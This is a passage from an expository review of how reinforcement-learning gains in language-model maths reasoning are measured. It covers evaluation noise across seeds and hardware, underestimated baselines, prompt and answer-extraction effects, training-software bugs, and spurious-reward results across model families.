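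The token limit can also change the size of a measured gain. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 83 AMC problems. Lowering the limit from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens reduced the original model's accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3% and the GRPO model's from 79.6% to 74.9%, so the measured gain rose from 13.6 to 17.6 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts, which were a maths-specific instruction in the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the template without an instruction, and the bare question. Of these, the maths instruction gave the best results for all three models they tested, and the bare question usually gave the worst. Meaningless placeholder text, however, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct a higher score on MATH-500 than the maths instruction did. Base models, which have not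 learned the chat format, can do better without a template. A prompt that suits the RL-trained model may therefore lower its baseline's score.

### Harness and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the effect of the evaluation harness by running two models on AIME 2024 in both lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each. R1-Distill scored 26.6 in both. S1.1-7B scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other, a larger gap than the 1 to 2 points the paper says is general for harness differences. With a single-seed standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 4 points. The 4.5-point gap may therefore be noise, and the test could not have detected an effect of 1 or 2 points.

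The same models also scored differently on five computing clusters. On AIME 2024, the gaps reached 8 points for one of the 1.5-billion-parameter Open-RS models and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, even after averaging over seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to remove these differences in three steps:

- They put the software in a standard container and used the same type of GPU on two platforms. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3 ± 3.8 on one and 11.3 ± 3.6 on the other.
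- They turned on deterministic GPU settings. OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0 ± 4.6 on one type of GPU and 57.1 ± 5.2 on another.
- They updated the software and repeated the test on one cluster. Bespoke-Stratos-7B still ranged from 19.3 to 23.0.

The paper concludes that hardware and software add "irreducible noise", with differences of 2 to 5 points that persist under strict controls. Its figures don't quite support this. The paper notes that the 4-point gap in the first test exceeds the standard deviation, but the gap should be compared with the standard error of the difference. If each score averages ten seeds, as is usual in these experiments, the gap is 2.4 standard errors in the first test (p ≈ 0.03) and 1.9 in the second (p ≈ 0.08), which is weak evidence that one machine is better for a model than another.

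Changing the machine probably acts much like changing the evaluation seed, because rounding differences lead the model to generate what is effectively a new sample. Averaging over more answers would reduce this noise. A software error or a different number format could still shift the average, so testing a model and its baseline on the same machine is an easy precaution.

### Results by starting model

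For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used one evaluation harness and one type of rented GPU. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with ten seeds, and on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench with three. For each problem, they averaged a model's accuracy over the seeds and subtracted the average for the model it was trained from. They tested whether the differences were positive overall, using a paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normality. They called a gain significant if p was below 0.01.

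Most of the early RL-trained versions of R1-Distill showed little or no gain. None of Open-RS's reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench was significant in the re-test. STILL-3 and Light-R1 also showed no significant gain. The L1 models did not beat R1-Distill either, but they were trained to write shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. II-Thought improved modestly, mostly on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL improved significantly on many benchmarks, and a later model, Nemotron-RR, did so more robustly.

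RL on Qwen2.5 base models worked more consistently. Oat-Zero, LIMR and SimpleRL-Zoo all improved significantly on their starting models, especially on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Most of the RL-trained models did not surpass Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions, though Open Reasoner Zero consistently did. The paper says in one place that the gains from RL were roughly comparable to those from instruction tuning and sometimes slightly higher, but in another that instruction tuning often remained superior. Under both descriptions, RL improved on the base models, and most of the disagreement is about which baseline to use.

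At 32 billion parameters, the model trained with the RL method DAPO outperformed both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. INTELLECT-2 was not meaningfully better than its starting model, QwQ-32B.

A gain in pass@1 can also come with a loss in pass@k. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL solved more problems than R1-Distill when each model had one attempt per problem, but generally fewer when each had many attempts, up to 128. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the loss minor.

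### A significance test on four of the scores

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to check some of these verdicts. With ten evaluation seeds per model, the standard error of DeepScaleR's gain over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 is

√(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10) = 2.6 points

The gain is 8.3 points, or 3.2 standard errors. The table gives the results of Welch's t-test for DeepScaleR and two other models.

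| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain over R1-Distill (28.7 ± 4.8) | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.005 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.018 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, STILL-3 would count as an improvement at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.017, which STILL-3 narrowly misses and DeepScaleR meets. Hochlehnert and colleagues reached the same conclusions, but they tested many more than three models. With ten comparisons the threshold would be 0.005, and DeepScaleR would be borderline. All three gains are also measured against the same R1-Distill score, so if an unlucky set of seeds lowered that score, all three are too large.

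The paper's opening figure appears to contradict its conclusion about DeepScaleR. The figure compares the gains of several RL methods with the full range of R1-Distill's scores across seeds and sampling settings, and according to the caption, the methods do not significantly outperform R1-Distill. But single scores vary much more than ten-seed averages, so a gain between averages can fall inside that range and still be significant.

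The t-test above treats the 30 problems as fixed. The paper's own test compares models problem by problem, so it also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of problems. If the two models' chances of solving a problem have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the standard error of DeepScaleR's gain rises from 2.6 to 3.9 points. The gain is then 2.1 standard errors, which would not be significant at the paper's 1% level. AIME 2024 alone is not strong evidence that DeepScaleR is better at competition problems in general, and DeepScaleR's results on the other benchmarks matter more.

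None of these tests accounts for variation between training seeds, because each method has only one released checkpoint. If retraining DeepScaleR changed its true accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for the recipe's gain on these 30 problems would be 5.6 points, and the 8.3-point gain would no longer be significant. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the gain would remain significant. The re-test shows that the released DeepScaleR model beats R1-Distill, but not that training it again would repeat the gain. Likewise, the result for Open-RS1 applies to only one checkpoint, although two other Open-RS checkpoints also showed no significant gain.

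### AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025

Several RL-trained models improved significantly on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training recipes overfit to the older test. This is plausible, because developers could use AIME 2024 scores to choose settings and checkpoints, and some training data may have contained its problems. But the 2025 test was also harder, so a lower score on it is evidence of overfitting only if the gain over the baseline also shrank.

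A model's gains on two benchmarks may not differ significantly even if only one of them is significant. If each gain has a standard error of 3.9 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.5 points. The gain on AIME 2025 would therefore have to be about 11 points smaller than the gain on AIME 2024 for the difference to be significant. DeepScaleR gained only 8.3 points on AIME 2024, so even a gain of zero on AIME 2025 would not have been significantly smaller.

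Data from Gkountouras and colleagues show a similar pattern in models trained on neither AIME set. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 83 AMC problems using several methods. One method, TTRL, is RL that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer. Another, their own CANON, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt contains a solution that reached the majority answer. The table shows each method's gain in points, including on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

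| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, 180 steps | 7.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| TTRL | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CANON | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Every gain is larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Part of the difference comes from a low baseline score on AIME 2024, where the original model scored 32.5 in the test used here but 33.5 and 34.0 with two other evaluation seeds. For CANON, the 95% interval for the gain is 3.3 to 11.0 points on AIME 2024 and −1.9 to 6.8 on AIME 2025, so only the AIME 2024 gain is significant. The difference between the two gains is not significant, at about 1.5 standard errors. On AIME 2026, which is newer than the model's training data, CANON gained 1.0 point, which is within evaluation noise. These results are consistent with either a small general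 improvement or one that is partly specific to the older problems.

### Whether SFT generalises better

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that SFT models beat their instruction-tuned baselines on all the benchmarks, including AIME 2025, and concluded that SFT generalises better than RL. But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The SFT models S1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B were trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the RL-trained models mostly had to find solutions themselves. DeepSeek-R1 also owed much of its ability to RL, so the SFT models' gains are partly due to RL.

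The baselines differ as well. R1-Distill is an SFT model that has already learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the gain measured for an RL-trained version of it excludes the benefit of that step. The SFT models' gains were measured over ordinary instruction-tuned models and include the whole benefit of learning from a stronger teacher. The paper also classifies Eurus2 Prime inconsistently, listing it as an RL model in one place and discussing it with the SFT models in another.

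The experiments of Gkountouras and colleagues come close to a fairer comparison, with the same starting model, the same problems and no stronger teacher. On all three benchmarks in the table above, 60 steps of GRPO produced larger gains than SFT on the model's own correct answers. SFT did better than 180 steps of GRPO only on AIME 2025. The differences are mostly small, GRPO used at least seven times as much computation, and there seems to have been only one training run for each method. Still, there is no sign in these results that SFT generalises better without a stronger teacher.

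SFT models can overfit too. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that OpenThinker2 did significantly worse than the original OpenThinker on benchmarks that its developers' announcement did not include. They suspected that the choice of training data had favoured the benchmarks in the announcement. The re-test is still a reason to prefer SFT for someone who wants a good small model and has access to a strong teacher. It provides much less evidence about how to improve a model that has no stronger teacher.

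### Recommended evaluation practice

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least 30 evaluation seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation, though they used ten themselves to save computation. If the claim is about mathematics in general, adding seeds soon stops helping. In the DeepScaleR example, the standard error was 3.9 points with ten seeds. Using 30 seeds would reduce it only to 3.3, and no number of seeds could bring it below 2.9. Testing on four times as many problems with ten seeds would halve the 3.9-point error to 2.0.

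They also recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Separate tuning avoids favoring whichever model suits a shared setting, but it can introduce selection bias if researchers tune on the test problems. For example, choosing the best of 11 temperatures by ten-seed averages on AIME would inflate a score by about 2.5 points even if temperature had no effect. Gkountouras and colleagues avoided this bias in their learning rates by choosing them on problems that appear in none of their test benchmarks.

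The recommended evaluation harness allows long answers, uses the chat template of any instruction-tuned model, and accepts equivalent mathematical expressions instead of requiring an exact text match. Exact matching can make a change in formatting look like a gain in reasoning, because RL may teach a model to write "1/2", the form the program expects, where it previously wrote "0.5".

Hochlehnert and colleagues ask developers to publish their code, prompts and model outputs, and they released their own along with a software container. Others can use the saved outputs to run paired tests without generating the answers again. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have used the standardised scores to dispute the baselines in other RL papers.

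## Comparison baselines that were measured or trained too low

A reported gain can be consistent across many training seeds and still be too large if the baseline was too low in every run. Researchers may test the starting model in a way that misses its correct answers or brings out its worst reasoning. They may also compare their method with a rival method that they trained badly. Neither mistake increases the spread between runs, so error bars don't reveal it.

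### Starting scores in seven RL papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for low starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers. One was about random rewards, one about training on a single example, and three about rewarding a model's own confidence. For each paper, they compared the reported pre-RL score with the same model's score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting score was so far below the outside figure that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the model's score after RL was lower than the outside figure for the same model before RL.

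The essay suggests several causes of low baseline scores, including unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature and tight limits on answer length. Researchers can fix all of these without training the model. If a better prompt raises the score as much as RL does, RL may have taught the model little more than how to adapt to the test setup.

The outside figures are not always directly comparable, because Qwen's official tests put a few worked examples in the prompt, while some of the RL papers used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat changing the prompt, which requires no training. That standard is reasonable for a claim about reasoning ability, but less relevant to the narrower claim that a certain reward raises the score under a certain prompt.

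Chandak and colleagues only compared published numbers, although *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes their essay as an attempt to replicate the seven papers. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the numerical baseline was too weak, so weak baselines are not limited to RL.

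### Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including random ones that ignored the answer. It reported that the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other RL papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows the gains recalculated with 64.3% as the baseline instead of 49.4%.

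| Reward | Score after RL | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Model's own majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct answer, one training example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Chosen wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer in the requested box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak and colleagues quote a 28.8-point gain for the correct-answer reward from an earlier version of the paper, of which 13.9 points would remain after correcting the baseline. *Spurious Rewards*, a short note on the paper by Graphcore Research, applies the same correction in round numbers, leaving gains of about 15 points for rewarding correct answers, 10 for wrong answers, 5 for random rewards and none for rewarding boxed answers.

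The change of baseline also alters how random rewards compare with correct ones. When gains are measured from 49.4%, random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct ones, which Shao and colleagues describe as nearly matching it. That share falls to 46% when gains are measured from 64.3%.

The remainders are rough because each is the difference between scores from two test set-ups. With one answer to each of 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points for a single score and 3 for the difference between two. The 14-point remainder is well above that error, but the 6.5 points for random rewards are only about two standard errors. The result also depends on the length of training, since halfway through, after 150 steps, the model trained on random rewards scored 65.0%, practically the same as the outside baseline.

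### Whether a better test would raise both scores

A reader of the essay objected that its evidence fitted two explanations equally well. Better testing might raise only the score before RL, which would remove much of the gain, or it might add 15 points to every model, including the RL-trained ones, and leave the gain unchanged. Telling these apart would require testing the models from before and after RL in the same way.

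Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be better, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' developers had not released their trained models. They said they mainly wanted to ask whether RL is improving reasoning if a change of test settings can raise accuracy. The reader concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims. This is a weaker criticism than saying that the claims are false, and the evidence in the essay supports it.

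Better testing is unlikely to add 15 points to every model's score. If it did, the model trained on correct answers would score about 93% on MATH-500, roughly ten points more than Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. In the same tests, Oat-Zero-7B, which gained 15 points over the same starting model, finished within a point of the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported. The testing problem therefore seems to have lowered mostly the score before RL.

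Shao and colleagues' own appendix also supports this. They tested the untrained model on MATH-500 with five prompts and recorded how often their program could read the answer. The last column below assumes that they counted unreadable answers as wrong.

| Prompt | Accuracy before RL | Readable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
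| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Switching from the default prompt to Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt raised the score by 12.2 points, which is most of the 14.9-point gap between the two teams' scores. The remaining 2.7 points are small enough to be noise.

Shao and colleagues then trained the model under each prompt, using the same prompt for training and testing. Before RL, the model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8% with "Math Problem:" and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, but after training the three scores were similar. If all three finished near 78%, RL added about 29 points with the default prompt and 15 with SimpleRL-Zoo's.

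*Spurious Rewards* suggests that prompting can bring out some of the behaviour that RL easily brings out, and that RL can bring out more. This is compatible with Chandak and colleagues' criticism, since the paper attributes the gains to abilities the model already had. The disagreement is partly about how much of the improvement requires training.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that papers may report different baselines because they use different prompts. It also says that the team's results are robust across prompts. RL does raise the score across prompts, but the size of the increase depends on the prompt. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, which Shao and colleagues published in February 2026, still gives the gains as 21.4 and 29.1 points. The follow-up post also links to models, so others may now be able to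 run the side-by-side test for that paper.

### One answer extractor for both models

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) ran a similar test on some other released models. Lyu generated answers from base models and their RL-trained versions, then scored the same answers both with extractors copied from public code and with a single extractor that accepts an answer wherever it appears in the output, whether in a sentence or inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}.

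In one example, a base model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its RL-trained successor put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only the box gave the base model no credit. On 500 questions from the science test ARC-Challenge, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with a more flexible one applied to the same answers.

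Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics by the SimpleRL developers, using three multiple-choice tests of other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with the flexible one, so 82% of the apparent gain came from answer format (95% interval 77% to 87%). Lyu also had language models read a sample of the answers, without giving them the answer key or identifying which model wrote each answer, and the share based on those readings was 77%. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

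These percentages do not apply directly to published gains. Lyu chose the prompts and used some extractors on tests that their developers do not use them for. The main figure also includes only comparisons in which the copied extractor found a clear gain, and the share falls to 75% when every non-zero gain is included. For one 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because its base model already boxed its answers when asked.

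On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base models boxed their answers about as often as the RL-trained ones, so extractors that read only the box showed almost no false gain. Missed answers therefore probably don't fully explain the low MATH-500 score in *Spurious Rewards*. The prompt table supports this, because even among answers the program could read, accuracy ranged from 63% to 82%. The prompts seem to have affected how well the model solved the problems, as well as where it wrote the answer.

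In either case, researchers can fix the comparison by giving the base model a few reasonable prompts, choosing the best one on separate problems, doing the same for the RL-trained model, and scoring both with an extractor that accepts several formats. Lyu shows that the scoring step needs only saved answers and a CPU.

### Two bugs in supervised fine-tuning

A fair comparison of training methods depends as much on how the baseline was trained as on how it was tested. Several recent "mixed-policy" methods combine imitation of worked solutions with RL in a single stage. Their developers reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software used for the SFT baseline.

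The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save GPU memory, training software splits each batch of examples into micro-batches. Training should then go as follows:

1. The GPU computes a gradient for each micro-batch, which indicates how to adjust the weights.
2. The GPU adds these gradients together.
3. The software copies the total to the computer's main memory, where the optimiser (the program that updates the weights) does its work. This arrangement, called CPU offloading, also saves GPU memory.
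4. The optimiser makes one update based on the whole batch.

A September 2024 change to DeepSpeed made it copy the gradients only after the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the gradients from later micro-batches, but the total never reached the optimiser. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight micro-batches, the model would train on only eight of the examples, and DeepSpeed gave no error message. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bug by moving the copy instruction to run after every micro-batch, and DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the change.

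The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Every token of the example answers should count equally. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average of 1.0. The correct average is (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000, or 1.1. OpenRLHF would instead average the two averages and get 1.5, which gives each token in the smaller mini-batch nine times the weight of a token in the larger one. This is harmless in pretraining, where every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, but example answers in SFT vary in length.

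Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. They also trained it in verl, a separate framework that does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with standard deviations over the three runs.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
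| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The total improvement of 5.7 points is about 12 standard errors, and the agreement with verl is good evidence that the repaired software works correctly. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the optimiser. The paper describes the effect of the loss bug as smaller but measurable, though the runs do not quite establish it. Fixing the loss bug added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimiser fix. These gains are 1.2 and 2.3 standard errors, both short of the 2.78 needed for statistical significance with three runs each.

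Training the same baseline with independently written software exposed the problem. Rerunning the faulty baseline would not have exposed it, since its three runs agreed to within a point or so.

### SFT followed by RL against the mixed methods

The LUFFY paper, which introduced one of the mixed methods, trained its SFT baseline in OpenRLHF but LUFFY itself in verl, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baseline's scores. LUFFY's published scores on the six benchmarks in the table above average 52.7, which is 4.4 points higher than SFT with the bugs but 1.3 points lower than SFT without them. The Prefix-RFT paper, which introduced another method, took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper, so its comparison has the same fault.

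Training settings can also lower a baseline. The SRFT paper trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT, it scored 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. They calculate that the better baseline reduces SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. The published lead was 6.2 points, because the SRFT paper reported a baseline of 49.7 rather than 48.3.

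For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues added RL to the corrected baseline. They ran SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO three times, with new seeds for both stages each time. The mathematics average below covers six benchmarks, with Minerva in place of MMLU-Pro, so it is not comparable with the averages above. The other average covers ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects | Source of the scores |
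|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 ± 0.2 | 52.4 ± 1.1 | three runs |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 ± 0.3 | 59.9 ± 0.9 | three runs |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | its developers |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | its developers |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | its developers |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | its developers |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | one new run |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | one new run |

In mathematics, SFT followed by RL scored 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best of the methods that mix the two. A shortened version with only 50 steps of RL scored 55.6 and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. SFT alone beat some of the mixed methods but scored slightly lower than SRFT and HPT.

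In this re-examination, RL still added 4.8 points to a properly trained SFT model, far more than the variation between runs. The gain was larger on AIME 2024 (6.8 points) than on AIME 2025 (1.6 points). Re-tests of released models showed a similar pattern.

Of the mixed methods, Limozin and colleagues trained only LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, once each, and took the other scores from the developers' papers. Both new runs scored below the published results, LUFFY's by 3.8 points in mathematics. The original runs may have been lucky, or Limozin and colleagues may have left out something that made the methods work, which would be the same kind of error that their paper criticises. SFT followed by RL still leads in mathematics when compared with the developers' own scores, which are the safer baseline.

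A lucky run is unlikely to explain the 3.8-point lead over SRFT if SRFT's results vary as little as those of SFT followed by RL. Differences in testing are harder to rule out, because SRFT's developers tested their model themselves. Limozin and colleagues followed the same general protocol, but the MATH-500 dispute shows how much the prompt can affect scores.

SRFT scored 2.6 points higher than SFT followed by RL on the other subjects. About three-quarters of that lead came from GPQA, where SRFT scored 46.4 and SFT followed by RL scored 40.6. SFT alone scored 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and RL then raised the score by 16 points. A model that knows some of the answers should do better than chance, so some of that increase could come from a change in answer format of the kind that Lyu measured.

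The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen much less mathematics in pretraining, are more one-sided. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed method. Limozin and colleagues explain that Llama rarely solves a problem before fine-tuning, so the RL part of a mixed method has almost no correct answers to reinforce at first. Running SFT first makes the model skilled enough for RL to improve it further. However, the scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from papers that used a simpler prompt, so the 22-point gap is not due to the training method alone.

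For two of the methods, it is partly an assumption that the bugs weakened the SFT baseline. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, which the bugs also affect, but did not publish its exact configuration, and HPT did not describe its SFT settings. The results of Limozin and colleagues undermine the published comparisons, but the team also points out that a mixed method might still help if it started from a well-trained SFT model.

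The same bugs could have affected RLHF research, because the optimiser bug also affects TRL, another popular framework for preference tuning. Their effect on a reported gain would depend on the comparison. If a team ran RLHF from a badly trained SFT model and used that model as the baseline, the bugs would weaken both models, and the gain could be too large or too small. If the team compared the SFT model with a method that skips SFT, the bugs would weaken only the baseline.

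### A comparison that gave the baseline more tuning

A simpler method might achieve much of what RL does. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a model writes many answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. RFT uses the same checker as RLVR but never learns from wrong answers. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared RFT with GRPO and deliberately gave RFT the advantage in tuning. RFT's learning rates and training lengths were chosen through 27 trial runs, scored on separate validation problems, while GRPO used one recipe adapted from an earlier paper, with no trial runs.

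Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a synthetic task, in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers, then computes a final value such as a sum or median. One training set contained only easy problems, another mixed difficulties, and a third, curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixture that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 test problems over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

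| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 74.3 ± 3.9 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 1.7 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Chaudhry wrote down the hypotheses, predictions and standard for success before training began. A difference would count if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a set of harder problems. This is slightly more lenient than a t-test, but the 10.9-point lead easily meets both standards. Chaudhry also predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained on the curated problems. RFT instead scored 2.7 points lower when trained on those problems than when trained on the mixed set, and Chaudhry reported that the prediction had failed.

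Only the comparison on curated problems was planned in advance. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results. The plan also called for equal numbers of sampled answers, but on the curated problems GRPO had 19,200 and RFT had 14,016. In the added comparisons, both methods had 19,200 answers and GRPO's lead was similar, which is some evidence that its lead on the curated problems didn't come from having more answers.

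Another departure from the plan involved long answers. The plan said a result should not be a headline figure if more than 5% of answers were cut off at the length limit, and every GRPO run on the curated problems exceeded that rate. Cut-off answers counted as wrong and GRPO's models had more of them, so this probably made GRPO look worse. Even if every cut-off RFT answer were right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder problems, 20 to 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

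The RFT baseline was well tuned but may still have been weak. It hardly improved on the untrained model's greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over RFT is nearly the same as its gain over the untrained model. RFT trained mostly on easy problems, because those produced the most correct answers. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept were for hard problems, where GRPO had most of its advantage. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have made RFT a stronger baseline.

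RFT also drew all its answers from the untrained model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at every step. When Chaudhry let RFT collect new answers three times, its score on the curated set rose by 3.2 points, and GRPO's lead fell to 7.7 points. Two earlier studies that Chaudhry cites, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, found that filtered fine-tuning that sampled from the current model in every round performed about as well as GRPO. The 8- to 11-point lead therefore applies to this version of RFT, on one task and one model.

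The size of the gain in this experiment also depended on how researchers tested the untrained model. With greedy decoding, the untrained model scored 67.3%, and GRPO's gain was 7 to 11.5 points. With sampling at a temperature of 1.0, it scored 42.5%, and GRPO's gain was 28 to 35 points. A single run that rewarded only a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised the sampled score to 60.3% but lowered the greedy score to 63.7%. If a paper had reported only sampled scores, that reward would have appeared to improve the model by about 18 points.

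## Changing the model family, the benchmark or the judge

A gain over a sound baseline may still depend on the choice of model, benchmark or judge. Researchers can check this by testing the same method with a different one. The best-known example in RLVR is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues tried the same rewards on ten models.

### Uninformative rewards on ten models

Shao and colleagues used GRPO and changed only the reward, comparing the usual reward for a correct answer with four others. The majority-vote reward went to answers that matched the most common of 64 answers from the model before RL training. The wrong-answer reward went to answers that matched a majority answer known to be wrong. The format reward required only a boxed answer, and the random reward depended on a simulated coin flip.

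Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 with all five rewards. Its starting score, which Chandak and colleagues criticised, makes these gains look too large. On AIME 2024, the correct-answer reward added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the random and wrong-answer rewards 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, the correct-answer reward did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

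The researchers then repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and eight models not specialised for mathematics. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo models stayed roughly flat unless they were rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with uninformative rewards.

Two published methods, TTRL, which uses majority votes as rewards, and one-shot RL, which trains on a single problem, also worked on Qwen models but often produced no gain on the other models tested. Many RLVR papers had tested only or mainly Qwen models. If a random reward can add ten points to a Qwen model's score, a similar gain from a new reward is weak evidence that the new reward contains useful information.

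### Why a method may fail on another model

If a method improves Qwen but fails on Llama, people who use Qwen still benefit, provided the gain holds on problems the Qwen model has not seen. The failure on Llama counts against the claim that the method works in general.

A method can also fail on a new model because it was poorly tuned. Shao and colleagues did not search extensively for good TTRL settings on the new models. For one-shot RL, they used the same training problem for every model, although its developers had noted that different models may need different problems. They also omitted a term from the training objective. On Qwen2.5-7B, their version scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the developers' own checkpoint scored 71.2%. Since this 16-point gap appeared on a Qwen model, a similar shortfall on Llama could easily come from the setup rather than the model family.

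Small changes to a reward can matter as much. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when trained with the format or wrong-answer reward, but the same rewards raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points when Shao and colleagues also required answers to contain no Python code.

Testing another model family properly therefore requires some tuning on it. This is feasible for small models, as each of these runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

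### Skills from pretraining

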